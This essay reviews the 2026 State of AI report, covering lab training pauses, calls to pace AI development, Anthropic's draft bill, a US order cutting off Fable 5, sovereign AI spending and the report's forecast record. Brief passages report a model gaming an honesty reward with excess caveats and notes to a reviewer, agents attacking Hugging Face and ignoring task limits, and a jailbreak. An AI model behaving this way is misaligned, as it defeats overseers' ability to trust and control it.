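| August | Anthropic pauses its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks | A new filter against escapes and, for some, a manual review |
| November | Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model to January | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment |

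By February, Anthropic's model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that never mentioned one. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its environments.

Anthropic's August pause applied only to training in higher-risk environments, according to the company's statement, and most reinforcement learning was running again by 31 August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described the pause more broadly, reporting that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

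OpenAI also slowed work on one model, Astra. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety policy, which requires stronger safeguards before development continues. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading lab had previously slowed a model over cyber risks. GPT-6 Astra was in the public rankings less than two months later. OpenAI gave no restart date for its largest RL run.

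Amodei calls Anthropic's November delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks his model slightly understates the effect. He works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and favors a pause. His estimate is low because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use better methods. Even if he is right, Anthropic gets six more weeks to secure its computers before there is a new model to steal. It has also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

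### The calls to slow down

In late July, employees of the leading labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures soon afterwards, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the text. The signatories ask the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They ask only for the means to slow down later, although Benaich writes that employees were calling for "slower capability gains". This narrower request probably made the letter easier to sign. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, said that "ensuring there's the *option* is obviously good".

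The signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, according to an early count that used employee numbers from LinkedIn. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that, within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents than the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but he argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

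He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised the same access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also agreed that the pace needed to slow, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). So did Elon Musk, who sells Anthropic data center capacity.

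This agreement is limited. When OpenAI endorsed the July letter, it said only that AI development might "at some point in the future" speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. Amodei wants to start pacing development now, but considers stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Objections from both sides

Some opponents suspect Anthropic's motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's case would "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers, according to Fortune (2026). Trump himself blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges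 AI slowdown*.

Palihapitiya has a point about competition, since a large lab can afford evaluators and delays more easily than a start-up can. But a limit on the most capable models would fall mainly on the companies that build them, including Anthropic. Whether it would protect them from competition depends on the capability threshold in the rules.

Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about AI, criticized the employees' letter for "softpedaling" a danger to all of humanity. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, whereas Amodei hopes one or two extra years would help a great deal.

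Their disagreement matters because Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months. Even a one-year slowdown could use up that lead, unless China slowed down too. Amodei proposes to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement. Lifland doubts that any slowdown in the United States alone can last long enough.

### Would rivals follow?

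Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Two labs might both prefer that both slow down, but each gains customers by going faster whatever the other does, so both keep racing.

Anthropic itself once argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is", in a passage quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026). The company delayed its next model in November anyway. Amodei now argues that one lab's good practices spread because rivals copy whatever attracts the best job candidates. Altman's promise to admit evaluators fits this argument, although it is a much smaller commitment than delaying a model.

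The summer pauses did not set Anthropic or OpenAI back much. In early October, Anthropic led the Intelligence Index and OpenAI was tied for second with Google. But OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at around the same time and only for weeks, so this is weak evidence about what would happen to a lab that slowed down alone for a year.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Benaich asks who can require a pause, what permits a restart, and how anyone verifies compliance.

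### Who can require a pause

So far the labs have paused voluntarily. They cannot simply agree to go slower, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

He wants the government to be able to block a model's release, training or use inside a company if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on a model OpenAI had not released, and a law covering only commercial releases would not have applied to that model.

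The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require a pause with little preparation. The think tank IFP supports some preparatory work but is less sure how much automated research will speed up AI or how dangerous that would be.

### What permits a restart

Anthropic's April freeze had the clearest condition, because each environment had to pass the new review before it could be used in training. OpenAI's condition for its largest RL run is much vaguer. The company wants "more evidence of alignment", but its August statement gives no test score or other threshold. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Anthropic will extend its current delay if it is not satisfied by January. In both cases, the company that loses money during the pause also decides when to end it.

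A fixed waiting period would leave less to judgment. Amodei suggests that labs wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. A lab that finished such a model on 1 January could sell it right away but could not use it to help build a successor until March or April. A government agency could extend the period.

Anthropic is trying this with a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that this wait, if it stayed in force as progress sped up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Both figures are medians with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that even a short wait delays progress more than a single late training run, because it applies to every new generation of models.

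A waiting period ends on schedule whether or not the model is safe, so Amodei would also block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. That brings back the judgment calls, which Lifland thinks are unavoidable at present because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He prefers a cap on the computing power that labs use for AI research.

### How anyone could verify it

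None of these pauses cut off customers. Anthropic's November delay, for instance, leaves all its current models on sale. Serving customers brings in revenue without changing a model's weights, so a rule that stops only research costs a lab much less than one that also stops service. But the same chips can be used for research and for serving customers, and evaluators would need to tell the two uses apart.

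Measuring a data center's electricity use would not be enough to tell model development from serving customers. During reinforcement learning, a model makes huge numbers of attempts at its tasks, and each attempt is inference, just like an answer to a customer. Agents that help with research also use inference.

Evaluators would have to see what each group of chips was doing. They could check that a training run had stopped by looking at the cluster's job records and at whether new versions of the weights were appearing. They could check that the remaining chips were serving customers by matching the tokens processed against customers' bills and confirming that the weights in use were still those of the released model. Checking a waiting period would require records of which model the lab's own research agents used.

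Small experiments are the hardest to catch. Karpathy's autoresearch agent needs only one GPU, which would be easy to hide among the many thousands in a frontier lab. A cap on total research computing does not require catching them, because it allows small experiments within the limit.

Job records and customers' bills are confidential, which is the main argument for evaluators who work inside the company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Even with this access, the public may not learn much, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's autumn report show. Verification between countries would be harder, since neither the United States nor China is likely to welcome the other's inspectors into its leading labs.

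### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, eight days after Benaich published, Politico released a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It contains specific answers to some of his questions. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a license, and the bill would override some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

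The word "imminent" sets a high standard. In September, Amodei warned that a catastrophe might become possible in 6 to 12 months, and a court might well decide that this was not imminent. The Hugging Face attack would probably not have met the standard either, because it did little economic damage. By the time the government could show that a disaster was close, it might be too late to go to court.

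A reasonable argument for a demanding standard is that it would make it harder for officials to block a model on thin evidence or because they disliked the company. But a law could require strong evidence of a serious risk without also requiring the harm to be imminent.

The lack of licensing matters most if labs choose their own evaluators. Under Anthropic's June policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, developers would hire their own evaluators, and governments would help set standards for the profession. Without a license or some other enforceable standard, a lab could pick the evaluator least likely to object.

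Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei took a stronger position on all three points in his second essay.

| Issue | Draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | Government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Government can block an "unacceptable risk" through a defined administrative process |
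| Outside testing | Evaluators need no license | Government agencies or organizations they license do the testing |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | States can go further "in most areas" |

Amodei also wrote that following AI regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on state laws and lawsuits, though he finds Anthropic's overall approach to safety "woefully inadequate". The principles are still only an outline, and their effect will depend largely on how a bill defines "unacceptable risk" and whether a company can keep training a model while it contests the government's decision.

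## Government control over frontier models, and sovereign AI

The US government had already blocked two models in June, without any of the procedures in Anthropic's later bill. On 12 June, it directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, which the company had released four days earlier. Benaich concludes that Washington can take critical technology away from the rest of the world "with immediate effect".

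### The June directive

The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an export control directive based on "national security authorities", but Anthropic did not name the statute. US export rules have long treated sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". This principle may explain how an export order could apply to foreign nationals inside the United States.

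The government was using export controls to restrict a service, since users of Fable 5 received only its answers, not its weights. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and said this was the only way to be sure of complying. To block only foreigners, it would have needed to know each user's nationality, which an address or a credit card doesn't show, since a French citizen may live in Boston and an American in Paris. Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they now need ways to check users' nationality.

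The government did not explain the security concern in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The company said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

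Anthropic had a product to defend, so its account of the evidence deserves some caution. Its objection to the government's standard is more convincing. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and if one narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a model, the leading labs could hardly release anything. But a jailbreak is more dangerous when the model is more capable, so a government could reasonably be stricter with a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws.

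Anthropic announced on 1 July, 19 days after the directive, that it had restored access. Benaich gives the date but not the terms. The precedent they set depends on whether the government withdrew the order after looking at the evidence, or whether Anthropic had to change its safeguards or check its users' nationality.

Even in its protest, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Amodei proposed something similar in his November principles. The June directive is a good argument for these principles, because a company can't correct a mistake in evidence it hasn't seen.

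### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has also tried to limit what the US government does with its models. Benaich writes that the Department of Defense wanted access to them for any lawful use, but Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack.

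The department's position has a good democratic argument behind it, because Congress, the courts and elected officials decide what the armed forces may do, and Anthropic is unelected. A supplier's restriction can also be unclear. If a missile defense system has only seconds to fire, officers need to know well in advance whether the supplier considers it fully autonomous.

The case for Anthropic's restrictions is that "lawful" permits too much where the law is older than the technology. For example, American agencies can buy location data collected by phone apps. They never had enough staff to combine such records into a file on every citizen, but AI agents could do it, possibly without breaking any law. This summer's incidents also showed that agents sometimes ignore clear limits on a task, which is a strong reason to keep a person involved when AI weapons are used to kill.

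Anthropic's refusal may not prevent either use, because the department can buy from another company. The restrictions will have much effect only if other labs impose similar ones or if Claude is clearly better for the work. In October, Benaich said that who sets the limits was still contested.

He also reports that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, has gone from "a meme in AI circles" to the subject of a White House executive order. His essay does not give the order's title or provisions, so the mention shows a change in official vocabulary but only weakly supports his broader claim that governments are asserting control over frontier AI. The June directive is much better evidence for that claim.

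### What is in the $138 billion

Other countries were worried about American restrictions well before June. In February, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that many countries were developing AI partly in case the United States restricted access, which it called "hedging" (CNAS, 2026). *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario by a group of AI researchers, placed such a cutoff in 2029 (Tech Policy Press, *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong*), but the actual cutoff came within days of the scenario's publication.

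Benaich adds up $138 billion in pledges for access to computing, infrastructure and domestic development, but his essay doesn't list the programs. The total could depend heavily on how each program is counted. For example, the EU's initial contribution to its planned AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centers, is €1 billion, but the plan seeks up to €10 billion in public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. This program could therefore add €1 billion to the total if only the initial contribution is counted, or about €30 billion if all the money sought is included.

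Stargate UAE, a data center project with OpenAI, could make a similar difference. Benaich (2025) wrote in *'Sovereign AI' is political branding* that the United Arab Emirates was spending $20 billion on it. If his list includes the project, it accounts for about a seventh of the total.

The total also mixes programs at different stages. A pledge is a government's announcement of a sum, often spread over several years, and it may include private money that no investor has committed. During procurement, the government chooses suppliers and signs contracts, and the project may shrink or slip. Delivery comes when researchers and companies can run models on the machines. A country that pledged $10 billion last week would add as much to the total as one that had already spent $9 billion of a $10 billion pledge. Benaich says that some of his programs are still in procurement and others have started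 to deliver, but he doesn't say how much of the $138 billion belongs to each group.

If governments spent all of it on AI data centers, at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, they would get about 3.6 gigawatts, roughly an eighth of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025.

NVIDIA's figure is firmer because it measures sales. The company reported more than $30 billion in sovereign AI revenue in its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in January. But NVIDIA decides which sales count as sovereign, and some of them may belong to programs that Benaich left out. Dividing the $30 billion by the $138 billion in pledges therefore doesn't show what share governments have spent.

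### What the CNAS index adds

CNAS measures sovereign AI by the number of projects rather than dollars. Its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) covers government-backed investment in domestic infrastructure, models and data, and excludes the United States and China. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023.

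A count of projects gives a regional language model the same weight as a giant data center, but it still shows how limited many countries' efforts are. Forty percent of the countries back only one project, and only a few, including India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, have working programs for computing, models and data.

Four fifths of the projects governments launched in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure, but many of the models that run on it come from abroad. Most model projects that disclose their starting point adapted a foreign open-weight model, and three fifths of those foreign models are American. Meta's Llama is the most common. Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model, now appears in five countries.

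A growing minority of governments train their own models from scratch. These make up about 40% of the model projects, and CNAS says all of them are far behind the frontier. About two thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, at least 40 times as many.

A smaller model can be good enough for a particular job, though. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. The adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout, according to CNAS, and the canton keeps control of it.

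### Why a local data center may not be enough

A data center in Paris or Jakarta needs chips, software, an operator and a model. A foreign government can interfere with each, but the effects differ.

| What comes from abroad | What happens if the supply stops |
|---|---|
| A closed model that its developer hosts, such as Fable 5 | Users lose it immediately |
| A cloud company's service | Customers have to move their data and software, which can take months |
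| Chips | Installed chips keep working, but the data center can't expand or replace them |
| An open-weight model | Downloaded copies keep working, but new versions may not arrive |

The June cutoff was of the first kind. It applied to people by nationality, so a foreign user would have lost access to Fable 5 even if the model had run in a data center in their own country. As Benaich writes, a domestic data center does not give a country control over the models inside it.

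A cutoff of chips is slower, but one also happened this year. In November, NVIDIA stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its restrictions, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The restrictions were meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centers in other countries. But Singapore and Thailand have sovereign models, and the Malaysian state of Sarawak has a sovereign AI project. A country can therefore lose its chip supply because of a rivalry between other countries. Benaich writes that governments keep returning to NVIDIA to build their domestic capacity, so many of them share this risk.

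Cloud companies are hard to avoid too. DeepL, a translation company in Cologne, had used European control of data as a selling point. In April it told paying customers that it would no longer process their data only on its own servers, because it was starting a partnership with Amazon's cloud business. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* argues that Europe's attempts to escape dependence by building its own AI industry can deepen it, since growing AI companies need capacity from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

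### Can Europe rent its AI?

In *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, published by Air Street Press a week after the directive, Benaich argues that European hospitals, banks and defense ministries increasingly depend on American AI, so a single order from Washington could disrupt all of them at once. The open-source alternatives, he writes, are either Chinese or behind the frontier, and building on Chinese models "trades one dependency for a thornier one". He also expects AI that improves itself to widen the gap between countries that build models and countries that only buy them.

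Benaich accepts that Europe can't match American spending. He wants it to have its own model, one good enough to make a cutoff from American models "survivable rather than catastrophic". European negotiators would then have an alternative when they ask for access. In October he suggested that Europe could also use data center capacity and land with a power supply as bargaining chips.

Some of his advice would help the start-ups his firm invests in. He wants governments to be early customers for AI and universities to take less from the companies their researchers start. The advice could still be right, but a European hospital or taxpayer might have other priorities.

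The hardest objection for Benaich to answer is that independence has drawbacks every day, while a cutoff may never come. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, found that most products sold as sovereign rely on foreign technology. They advise governments to seek more choice while keeping access to frontier models, rather than treat sovereignty as a goal in itself. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* adds that economies of scale will probably limit frontier development to a few companies, whatever other countries spend.

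Suppose an American model saves a hospital €100 a day and a European one saves it €80. Using the European model all year costs the hospital €7,300 in lost savings. Using the American model and losing it for 19 days, as in June, costs €1,900 without a backup, but only €380 if the European model takes over. The hospital does best by using the American model and keeping the European one in reserve. Using only the European model would be better than using the American one without a backup if cutoffs lasted more than 73 days a year, or if a sudden stop did much more harm than the lost savings, as it might in an emergency department.

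Benaich could accept most of this, because he asks for a fallback. The disagreement is over whether Europe has to train it itself. A downloaded copy of a Chinese model would keep working whatever Beijing or Washington decided, as long as its users had computers to run it on. Those users would still rely on China for the next version and would have to check the model for hidden flaws. That may be acceptable for translating documents, but a defense ministry would probably want something else.

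The economist Luis Garicano proposes a compromise in which Europe would adopt AI quickly, regulate to keep the market for models competitive, and build a shared open-weight model somewhere behind the frontier as "insurance". EuroStack, which campaigns for European digital infrastructure, supports the shared model but thinks regulation cannot restrain the big providers. A fallback model trained in 2026 might be of little use in 2029, so Benaich rightly says that Europe would have to pay for researchers, computing and energy through several generations of models.

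European governments also disagree about how far to restrict foreign suppliers. According to early reports described in a brief from ICLE, an American research center that takes money from companies on several sides of the issue, the European Commission would limit its restrictions to sensitive public data, such as health and court records, and leave private companies free to choose. France has pushed for stricter rules. The Commission's approach would concentrate spending on independence where a cutoff or foreign access to data could do the most damage. Another ICLE paper, *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026), warns that renting computing capacity directly isn't an easy alternative either. AI labs and hyperscalers have already reserved much of the best capacity for years to come, so smaller European buyers have to accept the price they are offered.

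### The gigafactories

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe plans seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026). She said Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty would cost €500 billion or more. The €30 billion matches the plan's combined public and private funding target, so it is probably the same money that Benaich described.

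At Epoch AI's price, €30 billion would buy roughly one gigawatt, or about 140 megawatts for each of the seven sites. That would be useful for European researchers and companies, but the EU's special envoy for industrial AI wants far more. *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (EUbusiness, November 2026) reports that the envoy proposed at the end of November to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. Fifteen percent of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025 would be about 4.4 gigawatts, and the total is growing fast. Even with the capacity Europe already has, seven gigafactories of this size would not get it to 15%.

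Benaich's chart makes Europe look even weaker by comparing the EU's initial €1 billion with the $733 billion that four American companies expect to spend this year. He concedes that the two figures measure different things. The planned €30 billion would be a fairer comparison, but it is spread over several years and is still only about a twentieth of the American total for this year.

Private companies are also building computing capacity in Europe. The French developer Mistral has borrowed $830 million from seven banks for a 44-megawatt data center outside Paris and aims to have 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. None of the banks is American, but the site's 13,800 main chips come from NVIDIA. Mistral would control the model and the building, which would protect its customers from a sudden cutoff like the one in June, but it would need American approval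 to keep expanding.

### What governments have agreed with each other

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

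Without a text, each side can decide whether "involved" means that a person approves every strike or only that a person switches the system on. The earlier summit in September produced something more practical. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. If a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese network, American officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident.

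On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write them, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

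The Geneva decision therefore doesn't settle Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. New international limits on fully autonomous weapons are unlikely before late 2028, and even then they may not bind the United States. Until the law changes, "any lawful use" could include some weapons that Anthropic's restrictions rule out.

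## How the report grades its own forecasts, and its record since 2018

Each edition of the report grades the forecasts, usually about ten, from the edition before. Benaich has a poor record of predicting what governments will do within a year. By July 2026, he and his co-authors had graded four geopolitical forecasts, of which one came true and one came partly true.

### The method and the totals

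The State of AI Report grades each of its forecasts as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line reason. A forecast is a hit only if everything in it happens, and many forecasts have several conditions. The report's accuracy page defines a partial as the right event at the wrong size, the right trend through the wrong company or country, or a threshold that was nearly reached. Anything further off is a miss.

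By October 2026 the team had graded 69 forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The accuracy page gives two success rates:

- hits only: 33/69 = 48%
- with half credit for partials: (33 + 6.5)/69 = 57%

The ten forecasts from the 2025 edition did worse than the 59 before them, with two hits, five partials and three misses. The hit rate was 20%, down from 53%. Counting each partial as half a hit, the score was 45%, down from 59%. This second drop is smaller because the team graded five of the ten forecasts as partials, compared with only eight of the earlier 59. If each forecast still had a 53% chance of being a hit, a batch of ten would have two hits or fewer only about once in 25 times. Bad luck is possible, but the 2025 forecasts were probably harder or graded more strictly.

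Before this batch, forecasts about industry did best, at 75% with half credit, and those about geopolitics and investment did worst, at 38% each. Each of those two categories had only four forecasts, so one hit in place of a miss would have raised its score to 63%.

Benaich's team says most of its missed forecasts were too early. In 2018, it forecast that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the trade war between the United States and China. The team graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. The explanation fits this example, but the team was right to leave the grade unchanged, because almost any forecast of growth or conflict looks merely early if one waits long enough.

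### The ten forecasts from 2025

The grades and reasons in this table come from the online scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

| Forecast | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A major retailer reports over 5% of online sales through AI agents, and spending on AI agent advertising reaches $5 billion | Miss | No evidence for either figure |
| A major lab opens up frontier models to win over the US administration | Hit | Poolside and NVIDIA released weights; Reflection promised to |
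| Agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | Partial | Three reported discoveries, but no broad agreement that they were significant |
| A deepfake or agent-driven cyberattack triggers the first NATO or UN emergency debate on AI security | Partial | AI risks reached the UN Security Council, but no attack is known to have triggered an emergency debate |
| A game generated in real time is the year's most watched on Twitch | Miss | The top five were all conventional games |
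| "AI neutrality" becomes a foreign policy doctrine | Miss | No such doctrine found |
| A film made with significant use of AI wins major praise and sparks a backlash | Partial | A short film won a public vote and a cinema chain then declined to show it, but wide acclaim was unproven |
| A Chinese lab overtakes the American labs on a major leaderboard | Hit | Kimi K3 led one Arena board in July |
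| Opposition to data centers takes the US by storm and sways some 2026 elections | Partial | Critics won primaries; November was still to come |
| Trump issues an order to ban state AI laws, and the Supreme Court finds it unconstitutional | Partial | An order targeted state laws, but no such ruling followed |

The shopping forecast was the easiest to grade because it contained numbers. The closest evidence came from the founder of a company called Instinct, who claimed about $1 billion in annual transactions. Benaich could have called that a hit if he had forecast only that agents would become "an important way to shop", but not with thresholds of 5% and $5 billion. The forecast also used the word "reports", so a retailer that passed 5% without telling anyone would not have counted.

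The leaderboard forecast was much looser. On 16 July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's leaderboard for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*. K3 scored 1,679, and Claude Fable 5 was second with 1,631. Under the usual Elo formula, voters would prefer K3's work to Claude Fable 5's in about 57 of 100 comparisons.

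K3 did not lead the broader rankings. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* notes that it was third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's previous flagship in Arena's general text ranking. The forecast still counts as a hit, because it specified only "a major leaderboard" and set no minimum time at the top. But a reader who sees only the forecast and the word "hit" would probably imagine something bigger, so the scorecard sensibly adds that K3 did not have an overall lead.

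### Did opposition to data centers sway the elections?

Benaich graded the data center forecast a month before the elections, and the November results settle its first half. Data centers lost all but one of the local ballot measures. The exception was a review rule in Harwood, North Dakota, whose ballot text didn't mention data centers. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 41 local measures, while *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counts 47. Campaigns also spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Of the 34 winning candidates for governor in races that the Associated Press had called, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions.

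It is much harder to tell whether data centers changed who won. Democrats took control of Congress and flipped at least five governorships in a national landslide, and voters had many other reasons to be angry. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but 89% said the same of the cost of living.

The answer also depends on how pollsters ask. In an experiment Lundry describes, the polling firm TrueDot.ai split its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes. OpenAI, which needs data centers, paid for the survey. But both halves answered in the same week, so the 24-point gap is good evidence that the first question exaggerates the effect. Only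 3% of the sample named data centers as their most important issue.

Even a small effect could decide a close race. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by about five points after running ads that called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". The issue decided the result if it moved slightly more than 2.5% of all voters from Husted to Brown, but national exit polls can't show whether it did.

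Some people close to the campaigns think opposition to data centers mattered. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat to win the post of Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, told the Associated Press that his promise to fight data centers was critical to his victory. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by four survey researchers for Talking Points Memo, suggests that the landslide and the backlash are related, because voters linked Republicans to an unpopular industry. The researchers' August survey, like Gallup's in March, found broad opposition to local data centers, but it didn't test whether that opposition changed anyone's vote.

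There is also evidence against a large effect. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, which left voters little to choose between. Another possible explanation is that Democrats used such ads mostly in difficult races. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

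I'd keep the grade at partial, because the forecast was about particular elections, and so far the only evidence that the issue decided any one of them is the opinions of candidates and commentators. With so many races on the ballot, the issue probably changed the result of at least one, so Benaich could now defend grading the forecast a hit.

Benaich could have avoided the problem by choosing a question that would be settled by his own grading date. The same problem arose in 2024 with a forecast that the authorities would investigate a generative AI company over misuse in the US election. It got a partial grade, with the reason "Not yet, but there's still time." Postponing the grade would have been better in both cases.

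### How generous are the grades?

Some readers find the grading strict. When Benaich gave the 2024 forecasts five out of ten, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, said that seven or eight would have been acceptable. The blog post that quotes him, *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), calls the result "tough but fair". The grade for a 2022 forecast, that NVIDIA would announce a strategic relationship with a company working on AGI, also suggests strictness. NVIDIA invested in several such companies, but the report graded the forecast only a partial because NVIDIA had not picked one.

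Other old grades are too generous. In 2020 the report forecast "the first 10 trillion parameter model" (parameters are roughly a model's weights). It counted this forecast as correct because Microsoft had demonstrated training models with up to 32 trillion parameters. Demonstrating that a system can handle a model of that size is different from producing a finished model that people can use.

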